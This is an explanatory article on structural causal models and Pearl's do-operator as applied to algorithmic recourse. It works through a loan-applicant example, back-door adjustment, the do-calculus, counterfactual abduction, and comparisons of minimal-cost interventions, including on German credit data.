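# Structural causal models and the do-operator for evaluating applicants' interventions in algorithmic decision systems

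## What is a structural causal model of applicants and decisions?

Banks, employers and universities use algorithms to accept or reject applicants. A rejected applicant can often change something and apply again, and researchers call advice on what to change *algorithmic recourse*. Giving such advice requires predicting the effects of a change, including those on the applicant's other circumstances. A structural causal model is a set of equations for making these predictions. It has one equation for each quantity of interest, which describes how that quantity arises from its causes.

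*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) describes a loan applicant who earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The bank's decision rule is a function h from an applicant's features to acceptance or rejection. It adds the salary to five times the balance and grants the loan if the total reaches $225,000. This applicant's total is $200,000, so the bank refuses. The applicant asks whether a $10,000 raise would change the decision.

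The bank can run h on any salary and balance, but to answer the applicant's question about a raise, it must also know the balance after the raise. If the balance stays at $25,000, the total comes to $210,000 and the bank refuses again. The applicant would then need a raise of $25,000 to be accepted. If the applicant saves 30% of the extra income, the balance grows to $28,000, the total comes to exactly $225,000, and the bank accepts. The bank can't determine from h which of these will happen, because h maps features to a decision and contains no information on how salaries affect savings.

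Ignoring the link between the features makes the advice too demanding in this example, but it can also make the advice too easy. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a lender that requires income to exceed spending by at least 1 unit, and an applicant with an income of 1 who spends 0.5. An analyst who treats the two features as unrelated will recommend earning another 0.5. But people who earn more tend to spend more. If spending rises by, say, 0.8 for each extra unit of income, the applicant needs a raise of 2.5. If spending rises as fast as income, no raise is enough.

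More records of the same kind would not fix this. The bank's files may well show that people with higher salaries have higher balances, but this could be because salary increases savings or because savings pay for training that leads to better jobs. A raise increases the balance only in the first case. Judea Pearl's *Causal inference in statistics* (2009) makes the same point with medicine. We cannot tell from the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases (how often each combination occurs) whether curing the symptoms would cure the disease, without adding an assumption about what causes what.

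### The definition, and the loan model

A structural causal model (SCM) is a way of writing such assumptions down. It has four parts: the variables the model is meant to explain, the noise terms, one function for each variable, and a probability distribution over the noise terms. Each variable gets an equation of the form

X_i := f_i(pa_i, U_i)

where pa_i stands for the direct causes of X_i and the noise term U_i for everything else that affects X_i and is not in the model. Karimi and colleagues use this SCM for the loan:

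- Salary: X1 := U1, where U1 is $10,000 times a Poisson variable with mean 10 (a random whole number that averages 10).
- Balance: X2 := 0.3·X1 + U2, where U2 follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $2,500.
- Decision: accept if X1 + 5·X2 reaches $225,000, and otherwise reject.

The decision needs no noise term because the bank applies a fixed rule. The average applicant in this model earns $100,000 and has a balance of $30,000, and the bank accepts about 60% of applicants. The model has no variable for whether an applicant would repay.

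A Poisson variable takes only whole values, so every salary in the simulated population is a multiple of $10,000, and the applicant who earns $75,000 could not have come from it. This does not affect calculations about that applicant, which use the equations but not the distribution of the noise terms.

The sign := means that the right-hand side determines the left and never the reverse. With an ordinary equals sign, X2 = 0.3·X1 + U2 can be rearranged as X1 = (X2 − U2)/0.3, which a careless reader could take to mean that putting $300 into a savings account raises one's salary by $1,000.

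Noise terms are also easy to confuse with regression residuals. A residual is the difference between an observed value and the fitted line, and the fitting procedure makes it uncorrelated with the predictors. A noise term represents real factors. For the applicant above, 30% of salary is $22,500, so U2 is $2,500, which might reflect low rent or a gift from an aunt. Pearl insists that whether such factors are correlated with salary is a question about the world, which no fitting procedure can settle.

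Finally, each equation has to be *autonomous*, meaning that it keeps its form when another equation changes. If an employer sets a new salary, the savings equation must stay the same. Autonomy lets an analyst represent an action by replacing one equation with a fixed value, written do(X1 = θ), and leaving the rest unchanged. This is a strong assumption about people, because someone might save most of a raise but little of their ordinary pay. In that case, 0.3 would be the wrong number for the applicant's question even if it fit the bank's data perfectly.

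### Acyclicity and independent noise

Work on recourse usually assumes that the model is *acyclic*, meaning that no variable causes itself, either directly or through other variables. One can then draw the noise terms and compute the salary, then the balance, then the decision. Acyclic equations therefore have exactly one solution for given noise terms, and the model yields exactly one probability distribution. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) explains that neither is guaranteed when there are cycles. For example, if the equations are X1 := X2 + U1 and X2 := X1 + U2, substituting one into the other gives U1 + U2 = 0. There is then no solution for almost any values of the noise, and there are infinitely many when the noise terms cancel.

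Acyclic models are convenient, but some real systems contain feedback. The economists Heckman and Pinto (2013) object in *Causal Analysis after Haavelmo* that acyclic graphs cannot in general represent quantities that determine each other simultaneously, as price and demand do in a market.

The usual models also assume that the noise terms are independent, so that no unmeasured factor causes two of the measured variables. This is called *causal sufficiency* in the recourse literature, and it allows an analyst to estimate effects from ordinary records. In the loan model, for example, if U1 and U2 are independent, the slope of balance on salary in the bank's files is the effect of a raise on the balance.

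Suppose instead that rich parents help some applicants into well-paid jobs and also give them money. Then U1 and U2 rise together, and the slope mixes the effect of salary on savings with the effect of parents on both. If the correlation between the noise terms is about 0.63, savings in the files will be 35 cents higher for each extra dollar of salary, although a raise adds only 30 cents. An analyst who used the 35-cent figure would tell the applicant that a raise of $9,091 is enough. With that raise, the applicant would reach a total of about $222,700 and be rejected again.

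In *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, Pearl (1995) states that a model must represent any factor that influences two or more variables as a separate unmeasured variable, not as part of the noise terms. This makes the factor explicit but does not supply the missing measurements.

### Reading the graph

Every SCM has a *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In the loan model arrows run from salary to balance, and from both of them to the decision. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, use a hiring example in which a company screens candidates for a software engineering job. Part of their graph is a chain:

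master's degree → qualification → GitHub activity

The terms for causal relationships come from family trees. The degree is a *parent* of qualification because it is a direct cause. Activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, is a *child* of qualification because it is a direct effect. A variable's *ancestors* are all its direct and indirect causes, so the ancestors of GitHub activity are qualification and the degree. Its *descendants* are all its direct and indirect effects, so the descendants of the degree are qualification and GitHub activity.

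Most of the assumptions in a graph are in its missing arrows. An arrow allows for an effect, which could be tiny, whereas a missing arrow means there is no direct effect at all. The chain above has no arrow from the degree to GitHub activity, so it assumes that a degree increases GitHub activity only by making people better programmers. That assumption would be false if a university made its students upload their homework to GitHub.

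If the graph is acyclic and the noise terms are independent, the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's parents:

P(x1, …, xn) = P(x1 | pa1) × P(x2 | pa2) × … × P(xn | pan)

Pearl calls this result the causal Markov condition. It follows from ordering the variables with causes before effects. Any joint distribution is a product of each variable's distribution conditional on all the variables before it. Given the values of a variable's parents, only its own noise term can still vary, and that noise term is independent of everything earlier. The earlier variables that are not parents can therefore be dropped from the conditioning.

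For the hiring chain, the product is P(degree) × P(qualification | degree) × P(activity | qualification). This implies that among equally qualified people, those with a degree are no more active on GitHub than those without one. A researcher with a good measure of qualification could check this.

In the loan model, for instance, the formula gives the share of applicants who earn exactly $80,000 and still get the loan. The probability of that salary is 0.113. Applicants who earn it have an expected balance of $24,000 but need at least $29,000, which is two standard deviations higher. The probability of a balance that high is 0.023. The product of the two probabilities is about 0.0026, or one applicant in 390.

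### Seeing, acting, and what would have been

We can use the model to answer questions about what we observe, what would happen if we acted, and what would have happened to a particular person. Among applicants who happen to have a balance of $30,000, the bank accepts more than 99.9%, because people with that much in the bank mostly have high salaries. If somebody set every applicant's balance to $30,000, the bank would accept only 78%, because the low earners would still have low salaries. The bank would have accepted the applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 if their balance had been $30,000 and their salary the same.

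A bank that mistook the answer about seeing for the answer about acting would badly overrate the advice "get your balance up to $30,000".

### Where the models came from

The American geneticist Sewall Wright drew the earliest graphs of this kind. *Wright's path analysis* (Dong, 2024) reports that he invented his method in 1918 and soon used it to study how far heredity and environment explain the coat patterns of guinea pigs, assuming linear effects and no loops. Statisticians paid little attention, and social scientists rediscovered the method decades later. Economists contributed the idea of acting on a system. In 1943 Trygve Haavelmo predicted the effect of a government policy by changing one equation and keeping the others, and in 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold simplified this to "wiping out" the equation. *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* (Pearl, 2014) traces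 Pearl's do-operator to these two steps. Pearl's 1995 paper let the equations take any form, linear or not, and his 2009 survey presented equations, graphs and counterfactuals as a single theory.

The application of SCMs to rejected applicants is recent. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining a decision by a small change that would have reversed it. For example, a bank refused you at an income of £30,000 but would have accepted you at £45,000. Their definition holds all other variables constant, and they state that it does not rely on knowledge of causal structure. In 2019 Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu moved from explanation to advice by considering only changes a person can make, which rules out becoming younger. Karimi and colleagues responded in 2020 that one change causes others, and they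 added an SCM to the calculation. Their method needs the full set of equations, which is rarely available, so a further paper by Karimi and others that year used only the causal graph and data. Researchers have found it harder to do without the graph. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, study a lender that retrains its model after applicants have acted on its advice, and they still assume an acyclic graph with a known strength for every arrow.

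## What does the do-operator change, and what does it leave alone?

The do-operator represents an action as a change to the model's equations. Writing do(X_i = θ) means replacing the equation for X_i with the constant θ and leaving every other equation and all the noise terms unchanged. Pearl wrote this as set(X_i = x_i) in 1995, and the "do" notation came later.

If an employer sets a salary of $85,000, the loan model becomes:

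- X1 := 85,000
- X2 := 0.3·X1 + U2

The balance equation is the same as before, but a new salary now goes into it. If a relative's gift brings the balance to $28,000 instead, the model becomes:

- X1 := U1
- X2 := 28,000

The do-operator replaces the equation for the applicant's balance, so the balance no longer depends on what they earn. People usually keep saving after a gift, so Karimi and colleagues also define an additive intervention, which keeps the original equation and adds to it.

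The matching operation on the causal graph, called graph surgery, removes the arrows into X_i and keeps the arrows out of it. Acting on the balance removes the arrow from salary to balance and keeps the arrow from balance to the decision. Acting on the salary removes no arrows, because salary has no parents in this model.

### The truncated factorisation

In an acyclic model with independent noise terms, the joint distribution is a product of one factor per variable, P(x_r | pa_r). An action on X_i replaces the process that the factor for X_i describes and leaves the other processes alone. The distribution after the action is therefore the same product without that factor:

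P(x1, …, xn | do(X_i = θ)) = product of P(x_r | pa_r) over all r ≠ i, with x_i = θ

This is the *truncated factorisation*, also known as the g-formula. In the loan model, setting every balance to $30,000 leaves only the factor P(x1), the ordinary distribution of salaries. The bank would then accept 78% of applicants, the share who earn the $75,000 or more required at that balance.

The formula also makes it easy to compare acting with observing. To condition on X_i = θ, an analyst takes the cases where X_i equals θ and divides their joint probability by P(X_i = θ), which is the same for everyone. *The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) points out that for an action the analyst divides by P(X_i = θ | pa_i) instead, which depends on each person's circumstances. Applicants who earn $70,000 are very unlikely to have a balance of $30,000, so dividing by that small probability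 gives the few who do a lot of extra weight. Applicants who earn $70,000 make up 9% of all applicants but only about one in 1,800 of those who happen to have $30,000. After an action that gives everyone $30,000, they make up 9% again.

### Why only descendants can change

An action on X_i can change only X_i and its descendants. To prove this, we list the variables so that each comes after all its causes, which is possible because the graph has no cycles. We then draw the noise terms once and use that draw to compute every variable twice, with and without the action.

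Any variable X_j that is neither X_i nor a descendant of X_i has the same value in both computations. Its equation and noise term are the same in both, so its value can differ only if the value of one of its parents differs. None of its parents can be X_i or a descendant of X_i, because X_j would then be a descendant too. The same argument therefore applies to its parents, and then to their parents. Parents always come earlier in the list, so the argument ends at variables with no parents, whose values depend only on their noise terms.

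The proof compares two computations with identical noise, so it holds for each applicant, not only for averages. The proof doesn't show that every descendant will change. In the example from Plečko and colleagues, the gap between income and spending is a descendant of income, but a raise leaves it unchanged if spending rises by the same amount.

Karimi and colleagues use this result to criticise explanations that alter some features and hold the rest constant. They prove that an applicant who makes the suggested changes is certain to reach the suggested profile only if the altered features have no effects on other features. A raise fails this condition because it also increases savings.

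### Observing a balance and changing it

Suppose the bank compares two applicants and finds that one has $3,000 more in savings. We can use the loan model to predict how much more that person earns. The slope of the best linear prediction is the covariance of salary and balance divided by the variance of balance:

- Salary is $10,000 times a Poisson variable with mean 10, so its variance is 10,000² × 10 = 10⁹.
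- The covariance is 0.3 × 10⁹ = 3·10⁸.
- The variance of the balance is 0.3² × 10⁹ + 2,500² = 9.625·10⁷.

The slope is about 3.12, so the applicant with the extra $3,000 earns about $9,350 more on average. If savings were always 30% of salary, the difference would be $10,000. It is a little smaller because some people have more savings for reasons unrelated to pay.

Suppose somebody gives an applicant $3,000. The salary equation does not contain the balance, so the salary stays the same. *Separators and Adjustment Sets in Causal Graphs* (2018) notes more generally that if Y is a parent of X, then P(y | do(x)) = P(y).

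The balance is evidence about salary as long as salary helps to determine it. After the gift, the gift determines the balance, so nobody can infer anything about salary from it. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell make the same point with ice cream. When sales are low, the weather is probably cool. But if the city closes all the ice cream shops, sales are low whatever the weather.

The gift adds $15,000 to the bank's total (five times the increase in the balance) and leaves salary unchanged. An analyst who confused observing with acting would expect it to add another $9,350 through salary. For the rejected applicant whose total is $200,000, a gift of $4,000 would raise the total to $220,000, and the bank would refuse again. The analyst would expect a total of about $232,500 and advise that $4,000 is more than enough.

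Observing and acting do agree in the other direction, from salary to savings, because salary has no parents in the model.

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) classifies supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict from past examples, as a form of seeing. A decision rule that a bank trains this way can be very accurate about the people who apply, but that accuracy doesn't show what a gift or a raise would do.

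### Acting on several features at once

When an applicant changes several variables at once, the analyst replaces the equation for each one, cuts the arrows into it, and drops its factor from the product. If one of these variables is a descendant of another, this cuts the path between them. The table gives the results if every applicant in the loan model took the same action.

| Action | Factors left in the product | Share the bank accepts |
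|---|---|---|
| None | P(x1) × P(x2 given x1) | 60% |
| do(X1 = 85,000) | P(x2 given X1 = 85,000) | 16% |
| do(X2 = 28,000) | P(x1) | 67% |
| do(X1 = 85,000, X2 = 28,000) | none | 100% |

At a salary of $85,000, the average balance is $25,500. The bank requires $28,000, one standard deviation more, so only 16% of applicants succeed. When the action sets both features, every applicant's total is exactly $225,000.

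When all the equations are linear, there is a shortcut that the 2014 paper calls the path method. As *Estimating the effect of joint interventions from observational data* explains, it multiplies the coefficients along each directed path from the acted-on variable to the outcome and adds up the products, leaving out any path that passes through another acted-on variable. An extra dollar of salary adds $1 to the bank's total directly and 0.3 × 5 = $1.50 through the savings balance, or $2.50 altogether. If the action also fixes the balance, the extra dollar adds only $1.

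Getting a raise with everything else the same means acting on two features. To keep the balance at $25,000 after a raise, the applicant would have to spend the $3,000 that they would otherwise have saved. Karimi and colleagues object that methods which ignore causal links leave out the effort it can take to hold a feature constant.

### When past records are enough

All these calculations used the model's equations. A bank usually has only its records and perhaps a causal graph, so it needs to know whether that information determines P(y | do(x)). *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) gives the standard definition. An effect is *identifiable* if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same distribution of records also give the same effect.

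If the records contain every variable in the graph and the noise terms are independent, all effects are identifiable, as *Identifying Conditional Causal Effects* (2012) states. Every factor in the truncated product is then an ordinary conditional probability, which the bank can estimate if its records include people in the relevant situation. Nobody in the simulated population earns $85,000, so an analyst would have to estimate the balances at that salary by interpolating between $80,000 and $90,000.

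For a single action, the analyst needs only the parents of X. Summing the truncated product over all the other variables gives the adjustment formula, where z runs over the combinations of values that the parents can take:

P(y | do(x)) = sum over z of P(y | x, z) × P(z)

To calculate the effect of an intervention on X, we compare people who have the same values of X's parents, then average the results using the shares of those values in the whole population. Ordinary conditioning uses the shares among people who have X = x.

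Using the do-operator instead of ordinary conditioning can reverse a conclusion. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell give an example with 700 patients, in which 87 men and 263 women chose to take a drug and 270 men and 80 women did not. Among men, 93% recovered with the drug and 87% without it. Among women, the rates were 73% and 69%. The drug helps both groups, but only 78% of all those who took it recovered, against 83% of those who didn't, because most of those who took it were women, who recovered less often either way. Weighting the recovery rates for men and women by their numbers in the whole group (357 men and 343 women) gives an overall recovery rate of 83.2% if everyone takes the drug and 78.2% if nobody does.

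### Back-door paths

Often the records lack some parents of X. In the example of the rich parents, who increase both salary and savings, the slope in the bank's files is 35 cents per dollar instead of 30. The bank doesn't know how rich anyone's parents are, but it may have a record of gifts paid into the account. If parental wealth affects savings only through those gifts, the graph contains this path:

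salary ← parental wealth → gifts → balance

Comparing applicants who received equal gifts removes the influence of the parents, and the slope returns to 30 cents.

More generally, the adjustment formula holds with any set of variables Z in place of the parents if Z satisfies Pearl's *back-door criterion*. Z satisfies the criterion if it contains no descendant of X and blocks every back-door path. A back-door path is a route from X to Y that starts with an arrow into X and can then follow arrows in either direction.

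Adjusting for a variable on a path normally blocks the path. The exception is a *collider*, a variable that two arrows on the path point into. A collider blocks the path unless the analyst adjusts for it or one of its descendants. Adjusting for more variables can therefore make an estimate worse.

The decision in the loan model is both a collider and a descendant of salary, and an analyst could adjust for it by accident. Suppose the bank keeps files only on the people it accepted. Almost all applicants who earn $110,000 get in, with an average balance of $33,000. At $90,000, only the half with above-average savings get in, so their average balance is about $29,000, compared with $27,000 for all applicants at that salary. An analyst with these files would estimate that people save 20 cents of each extra dollar instead of 30, and would recommend bigger raises than applicants need.

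Sometimes no adjustment is possible. If the bank has no record of parental wealth or gifts, its files fit two models equally well. In one, a raise adds 30 cents per dollar and the parents account for the other 5. In the other, a raise adds 35 cents and the parents have no influence. The bank cannot tell from its files which model is right, so the effect of the raise is not identifiable.

### The do-calculus

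Some effects are identifiable even though no set of variables satisfies the back-door criterion. Pearl's *do-calculus* consists of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(). If an analyst can rewrite an expression until no do() is left, the records are enough to compute it. Each rule has a condition, which the analyst checks on the graph after removing the arrows into X, the variables already acted on:

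- Ignoring an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W block every path between Z and Y.
- Treating an action as an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if X and W block every back-door path from Z to Y.
- Ignoring an action: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W block every path between Z and Y once the arrows into Z are gone too (except arrows into those members of Z that are ancestors of W).

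In the loan example, there is no back-door path from salary to balance, so an analyst can estimate the effect of a raise on savings from people who already earn that much. A gift that raises the balance doesn't change the prediction of salary, because the only path between the two is the arrow from salary into balance, which the gift overrides. In the hiring example, a degree affects GitHub activity only through qualification, so once an action has set the qualification, knowing the degree doesn't improve the prediction of activity.

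Pearl's best-known use of the rules concerns smoking. Suppose an unmeasured gene causes both a craving for nicotine and lung cancer, so the back-door path is open, but smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, which doctors can measure. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell invented a deliberately absurd data set in which 15% of smokers and 90.25% of non-smokers have cancer. Tar is present in 95% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers. The gene does not affect tar directly, so these figures give the effect of smoking on tar. To get the effect of tar on cancer, they adjust for smoking, which produces a cancer rate of 55% with tar and 50% without. Combining the two steps gives a cancer rate of 54.75% if everyone smokes and 50.25% if nobody does, so smoking is harmful even though smokers in these data have far less cancer.

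In 1995 Pearl did not know whether the rules of do-calculus could find every identifiable effect. In 2006 Huang and Valtorta proved in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* that they can, and Shpitser and Pearl proved it separately. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) concludes that if the rules cannot reduce a question about an action to one about observations, no method can.

That holds if the analyst assumes only the graph. Further assumptions can make more effects identifiable, as Pearl's 1995 paper shows for linear equations. Suppose a new law raises pay in one region but not in a similar one, and affects savings only through pay. If salaries rise by $2,000 more than in the other region and balances by $600 more, then each extra dollar of salary adds 30 cents to savings, even if the analyst knows nothing about the applicants' parents. Without linearity or some other extra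 assumption, the analyst can in general calculate only upper and lower bounds on the effect.

### The graph as an assumption

Every method in this section takes the causal graph as given. Pearl calls this the basic limitation of his 1995 results, because observational studies cannot usually test the assumptions in the graph. An analyst may know only the graph's Markov equivalence class, the set of graphs that imply the same conditional independences. According to *Towards Robust Causal Effect Identification Beyond Markov Equivalence* (2025), an effect can then be identified only if no possible causal path from X to Y begins with a link whose direction is unknown.

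Salary and balance alone are such a case. If the arrow ran from balance to salary, an analyst with the same files and formulas would conclude that a $3,000 gift raises an applicant's salary by about $9,350.

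## How is the effect of an action on one applicant computed?

If every applicant in the loan model had their salary set to $85,000, the bank would accept only 16% of them. The rejected applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank wants to know how that salary would affect their own application. People who earn $75,000 have $22,500 in the bank on average, so a prediction for this applicant should account for their above-average savings.

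### Abduction, action and prediction

A counterfactual is the value a variable would have had for the same individual, with the same noise terms, under a different action. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, computes it in three steps:

- Abduction: use what we know about the person to work out their noise terms.
- Action: replace the equation for each variable that the person changes with its new value.
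- Prediction: solve the new equations, using the noise terms from the abduction step.

For a raise to $85,000, the steps are:

- Abduction: U1 = 75,000 and U2 = 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
- Action: X1 := 85,000.
- Prediction: X2 = 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

The applicant's total is then 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, exactly what the bank requires. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) uses a version of this example in which the total has to exceed $225,000, so the applicant would need one more dollar.

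We use the old balance of $25,000 only as evidence about U2 and don't assume that it stays the same. Pearl illustrates the difference with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", because we know that somebody killed him. Few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have", because without Oswald Kennedy might have lived. To evaluate the second sentence, we start from the circumstances of the time, remove Oswald's shot, and work out what would have followed. The applicant's question about a raise is of this second type.

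Abduction gives a single value for each noise term only if we have enough information about the person. Suppose we know that the bank rejected somebody who earns $100,000, but we don't know their balance. At that salary the bank requires a balance of $25,000, so theirs must be lower, which means U2 is below −5,000. Only 2.3% of applicants have such a low U2. After a raise of $2,000, the bank would accept this applicant if U2 is at least −6,000, which has a probability of 64% given the earlier rejection. If we skipped abduction and looked at everybody with a salary of $102,000, we would get a 99% probability of acceptance.

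The calculation also assumes that the noise terms stay the same when the applicant reapplies. Plečko and colleagues object that they often change. A student who retakes an exam after two weeks has about the same ability, but may have slept better or worse. The applicant with the $10,000 raise has no margin, so a $100 car repair paid from savings would lead to another rejection.

### A formula for additive noise

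In many models the noise term is simply added on, so that X_i := f_i(pa_i) + U_i. Abduction then gives U_i = x_i − f_i(pa_i), and we can put this straight into the prediction step. Karimi and colleagues obtain the following rule. A variable that the applicant acts on takes its new value. Any other variable becomes:

new x_i = old x_i + f_i(new parents) − f_i(old parents)

The applicant's new balance is 25,000 + 25,500 − 22,500 = 28,000, as before. In a bigger model, the analyst works through the variables in causal order, so that the new values of a variable's parents are computed before its own. If none of a variable's parents change, the last two terms cancel and the variable keeps its old value.

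The functions don't have to be linear. If people saved 20% of their first $80,000 and half of anything above that, the new balance would be 25,000 + 18,500 − 15,000 = 28,500. A constant added to f_i cancels, so an analyst who overestimates everybody's savings by $1,000 will still predict the right balance after the raise.

The three steps also work without additive noise, as long as a person's features determine their noise terms, but the answer can change. Suppose the balance is 0.3·X1·U2, so that each person saves their own fixed share of their salary. The applicant's balance is a third of their salary, so U2 is about 1.11, and they need a raise of only $9,375. Their record fits both this equation and the additive one perfectly, so the analyst has to know which is right to calculate the exact raise. A later section covers the usual case, in which the analyst doesn't know.

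### Nearest counterfactual explanations

Most earlier methods did not use an SCM. They looked for a *nearest counterfactual explanation*, which is the profile most similar to the applicant's that the decision rule would accept:

minimise dist(x, applicant's profile), subject to: h accepts x, and x is plausible

A profile is "plausible" if a person with it could realistically exist. If only one feature may differ, there are two candidates for our applicant: a salary of $100,000 with the same balance, or a balance of $30,000 with the same salary. Both give a total of $225,000.

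In the loan model, the advice about the balance is correct because the balance has no effect on salary. The advice about salary is to get a raise of $25,000, but $10,000 would be enough. If the applicant's salary did rise to $100,000, their balance would rise to $32,500 and their total to $262,500.

Wachter and colleagues, who introduced these explanations, admit that they make "naive assumptions that variables are independent of one another". They justify this by arguing that accurate causal models are difficult to build and to explain to lay people, and that independence is a sensible assumption when people use the explanations to check their records for mistakes.

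The loan example supports the second reason. Suppose the applicant already earns $85,000 and a clerk typed $75,000 by mistake. Correcting the salary on the form doesn't add to the applicant's savings, so the corrected total is $210,000 and the bank still refuses. Holding everything else constant therefore gives the right answer for a typing error, but not for a raise. Wachter and colleagues also want explanations to help people get a better decision in the future, and their reasons are much weaker for that purpose. A causal model may be hard to build, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that no feature affects another.

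Beckers notes that the causal advice can also mislead people. An applicant who hears that a salary of $85,000 is enough may conclude that savings no longer matter and spend some, which lowers their total by $5,000 for every $1,000 spent. Beckers therefore wants an explanation to list the variables that the applicant must leave alone. Here it would add that the advice holds only if the applicant's savings continue to depend on salary in the same way. He also proves that the different readings of "if your salary had been higher" are equivalent when no feature causes another, which may be why people who assumed independent features did not need to distinguish them.

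### The least costly action

Karimi and colleagues replace the search for the nearest profile with a search for the cheapest action, which they call *recourse through minimal interventions*:

minimise cost(A), subject to: h accepts the applicant's counterfactual profile after A, this profile is plausible, and A is feasible

An action is feasible if the applicant can do it. To compare changes in different features, Karimi and colleagues divide each change by the range of that feature in the data, then add up the results for the features the applicant acts on. They report that by this measure, raising the balance by $5,000 is about twice as large a change as raising the salary by $10,000. This implies the range of salaries in their simulated data was about four times the range of balances. The table uses that ratio, so a dollar of balance counts as 1 and a dollar of salary counts as 0.25.

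| Action | Salary afterwards | Balance afterwards | Total | Decision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| do(X1 = 85,000) | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 | accept | 2,500 |
| do(X2 = 30,000) | $75,000 | $30,000 | $225,000 | accept | 5,000 |
| do(X1 = 85,000, X2 = 25,000) | $85,000 | $25,000 | $210,000 | reject | 2,500 |
| do(X1 = 100,000, X2 = 25,000) | $100,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 | accept | 6,250 |

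Raising the salary alone is the lowest-cost action that works. It adds $10 to the total per unit of cost, because the balance rises as well. Acting on the balance alone adds $5 per unit. If the applicant acts on both, the balance no longer responds to salary, and the salary adds only $4 per unit, so no combination of the two costs less than acting on the balance alone.

Karimi and colleagues prove that the minimum-cost action never has a higher cost than the action taken from a nearest counterfactual explanation, if that second action is feasible and achieves the desired decision. This follows from the definition, because the search for the minimum-cost action includes the second action among its options. The result requires the SCM to be correct.

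The comparison also depends on what counts as a cost. The usual assumption, stated in *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), is that changes to causes count but changes to their effects do not. Under this assumption, if somebody changes jobs and their salary rises as a result, the higher salary costs nothing extra. This seems fair for salaries but less so for savings, because an applicant who puts $3,000 of a raise in the bank can't spend it. If we counted that $3,000, the raise would cost 5,500, and increasing the balance by $5,000 would be cheaper.

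Finding a minimal set of interventions can be hard. If an applicant could change ten features, there are 1,023 combinations of features to consider, each with many possible values. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) therefore accepts a set that is only close to minimal.

### When advice from a nearest explanation is certain to work

An applicant can take a nearest counterfactual explanation as advice and change exactly the features that differ from the suggested profile. Karimi and colleagues' condition for reaching that profile is that the changed features have no descendants among the others. According to them, the advice is in general guaranteed to work if and only if the same condition holds.

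If the features the applicant changes have no descendants, no other feature can change, so the applicant ends up with exactly the profile in the explanation, which the decision rule accepts. If another feature is a descendant, its value will generally change too, and the rule may or may not accept the resulting profile. Karimi and colleagues set aside special cases in which a descendant does not change, such as a bonus that an employer pays only above some level of sales.

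The result concerns what an analyst can promise in general, without knowing the equations or the decision rule. The advice can still work when the changed variable has descendants. The applicant who gets a salary of $100,000 has a different profile from the one in the explanation, but still gets the loan easily. In the loan model, a side effect can only help, because a higher salary increases the balance and both count in the applicant's favor.

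An analyst could restore the guarantee by recommending changes only to features without descendants. In the loan example, the analyst could then recommend changing only the balance and could no longer suggest looking for a better job.

### When the advice asks for too little

In the example from Plečko and colleagues, the side effect hurts the applicant, who has an income of 1 and spends 0.5. The model is:

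- Income: V1 := U1
- Spending: V2 := α·V1 + U2
- Decision: accept if V1 − V2 is at least 1, and otherwise reject

Here α is the share of any extra income that people spend, and the applicant can act only on income. Abduction gives U2 = 0.5 − α. After a raise of δ, income is 1 + δ and spending is 0.5 + αδ, so the gap between them is 0.5 + (1 − α)δ. For the gap to reach 1, the raise has to be at least:

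δ = 1 / (2(1 − α))

Treating the features as independent means setting α to 0, which gives a required raise of 0.5. If α is really 0.5, that raise brings income to 1.5 and spending to 0.75, so the gap is only 0.75 and the lender refuses again. The applicant needs a raise of 1, which brings income to 2 and spending to 1. If α is 0.9, they need a raise of 5.

No raise is enough if α is 1, and if α is more than 1, a raise makes the gap smaller. The formula then gives a negative number, which means the applicant would have to earn less.

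The paper's solution is correct, but the inequality printed above it has a minus sign where there should be a plus, so spending appears to fall when income rises. Solving the printed version for α = 0.5 gives a raise of only a third. With that raise, income would be 1.33 and spending 0.67, and the gap between them, 0.67, would be too small.

If the applicant gets a raise of 0.5 and keeps spending at 0.5, the lender accepts. This advice consists of two actions, and the applicant needs to know about both.

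### A demonstration on German credit data

Karimi and colleagues also compared the two approaches on real records. The German credit data contain 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975, 300 of which went bad. Karimi and colleagues used four features:

- gender, which the applicant can't change
- age, which can only increase
- the amount of credit, which the applicant can choose
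- the repayment period, which the applicant can't set directly but which can change as a result of other changes

In their graph, gender and age affect the amount, and the amount affects the repayment period. They estimated the equations by linear regression, and trained a logistic regression and a decision tree to predict which customers were risky.

One of the customers predicted to be risky was a 32-year-old man with a loan of $1,938 over 24 months. The method without a causal model recommended that he wait six years. The causal method recommended that he wait one year and borrow $800 less. In the model, the smaller loan shortens the repayment period to 22 months, and the prediction becomes favourable. The next section discusses whether waiting to get older counts as an intervention.

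Karimi and colleagues report that the causal advice takes 42% less effort. We can check this with the ranges in *German Credit data set*, a description of the same data in the machine learning repository KEEL. Ages run from 19 to 75 and amounts from 250 to 18,424.

- Waiting six years costs 6/56 = 0.107.
- Waiting one year and borrowing $800 less costs 1/56 + 800/18,174 = 0.062.

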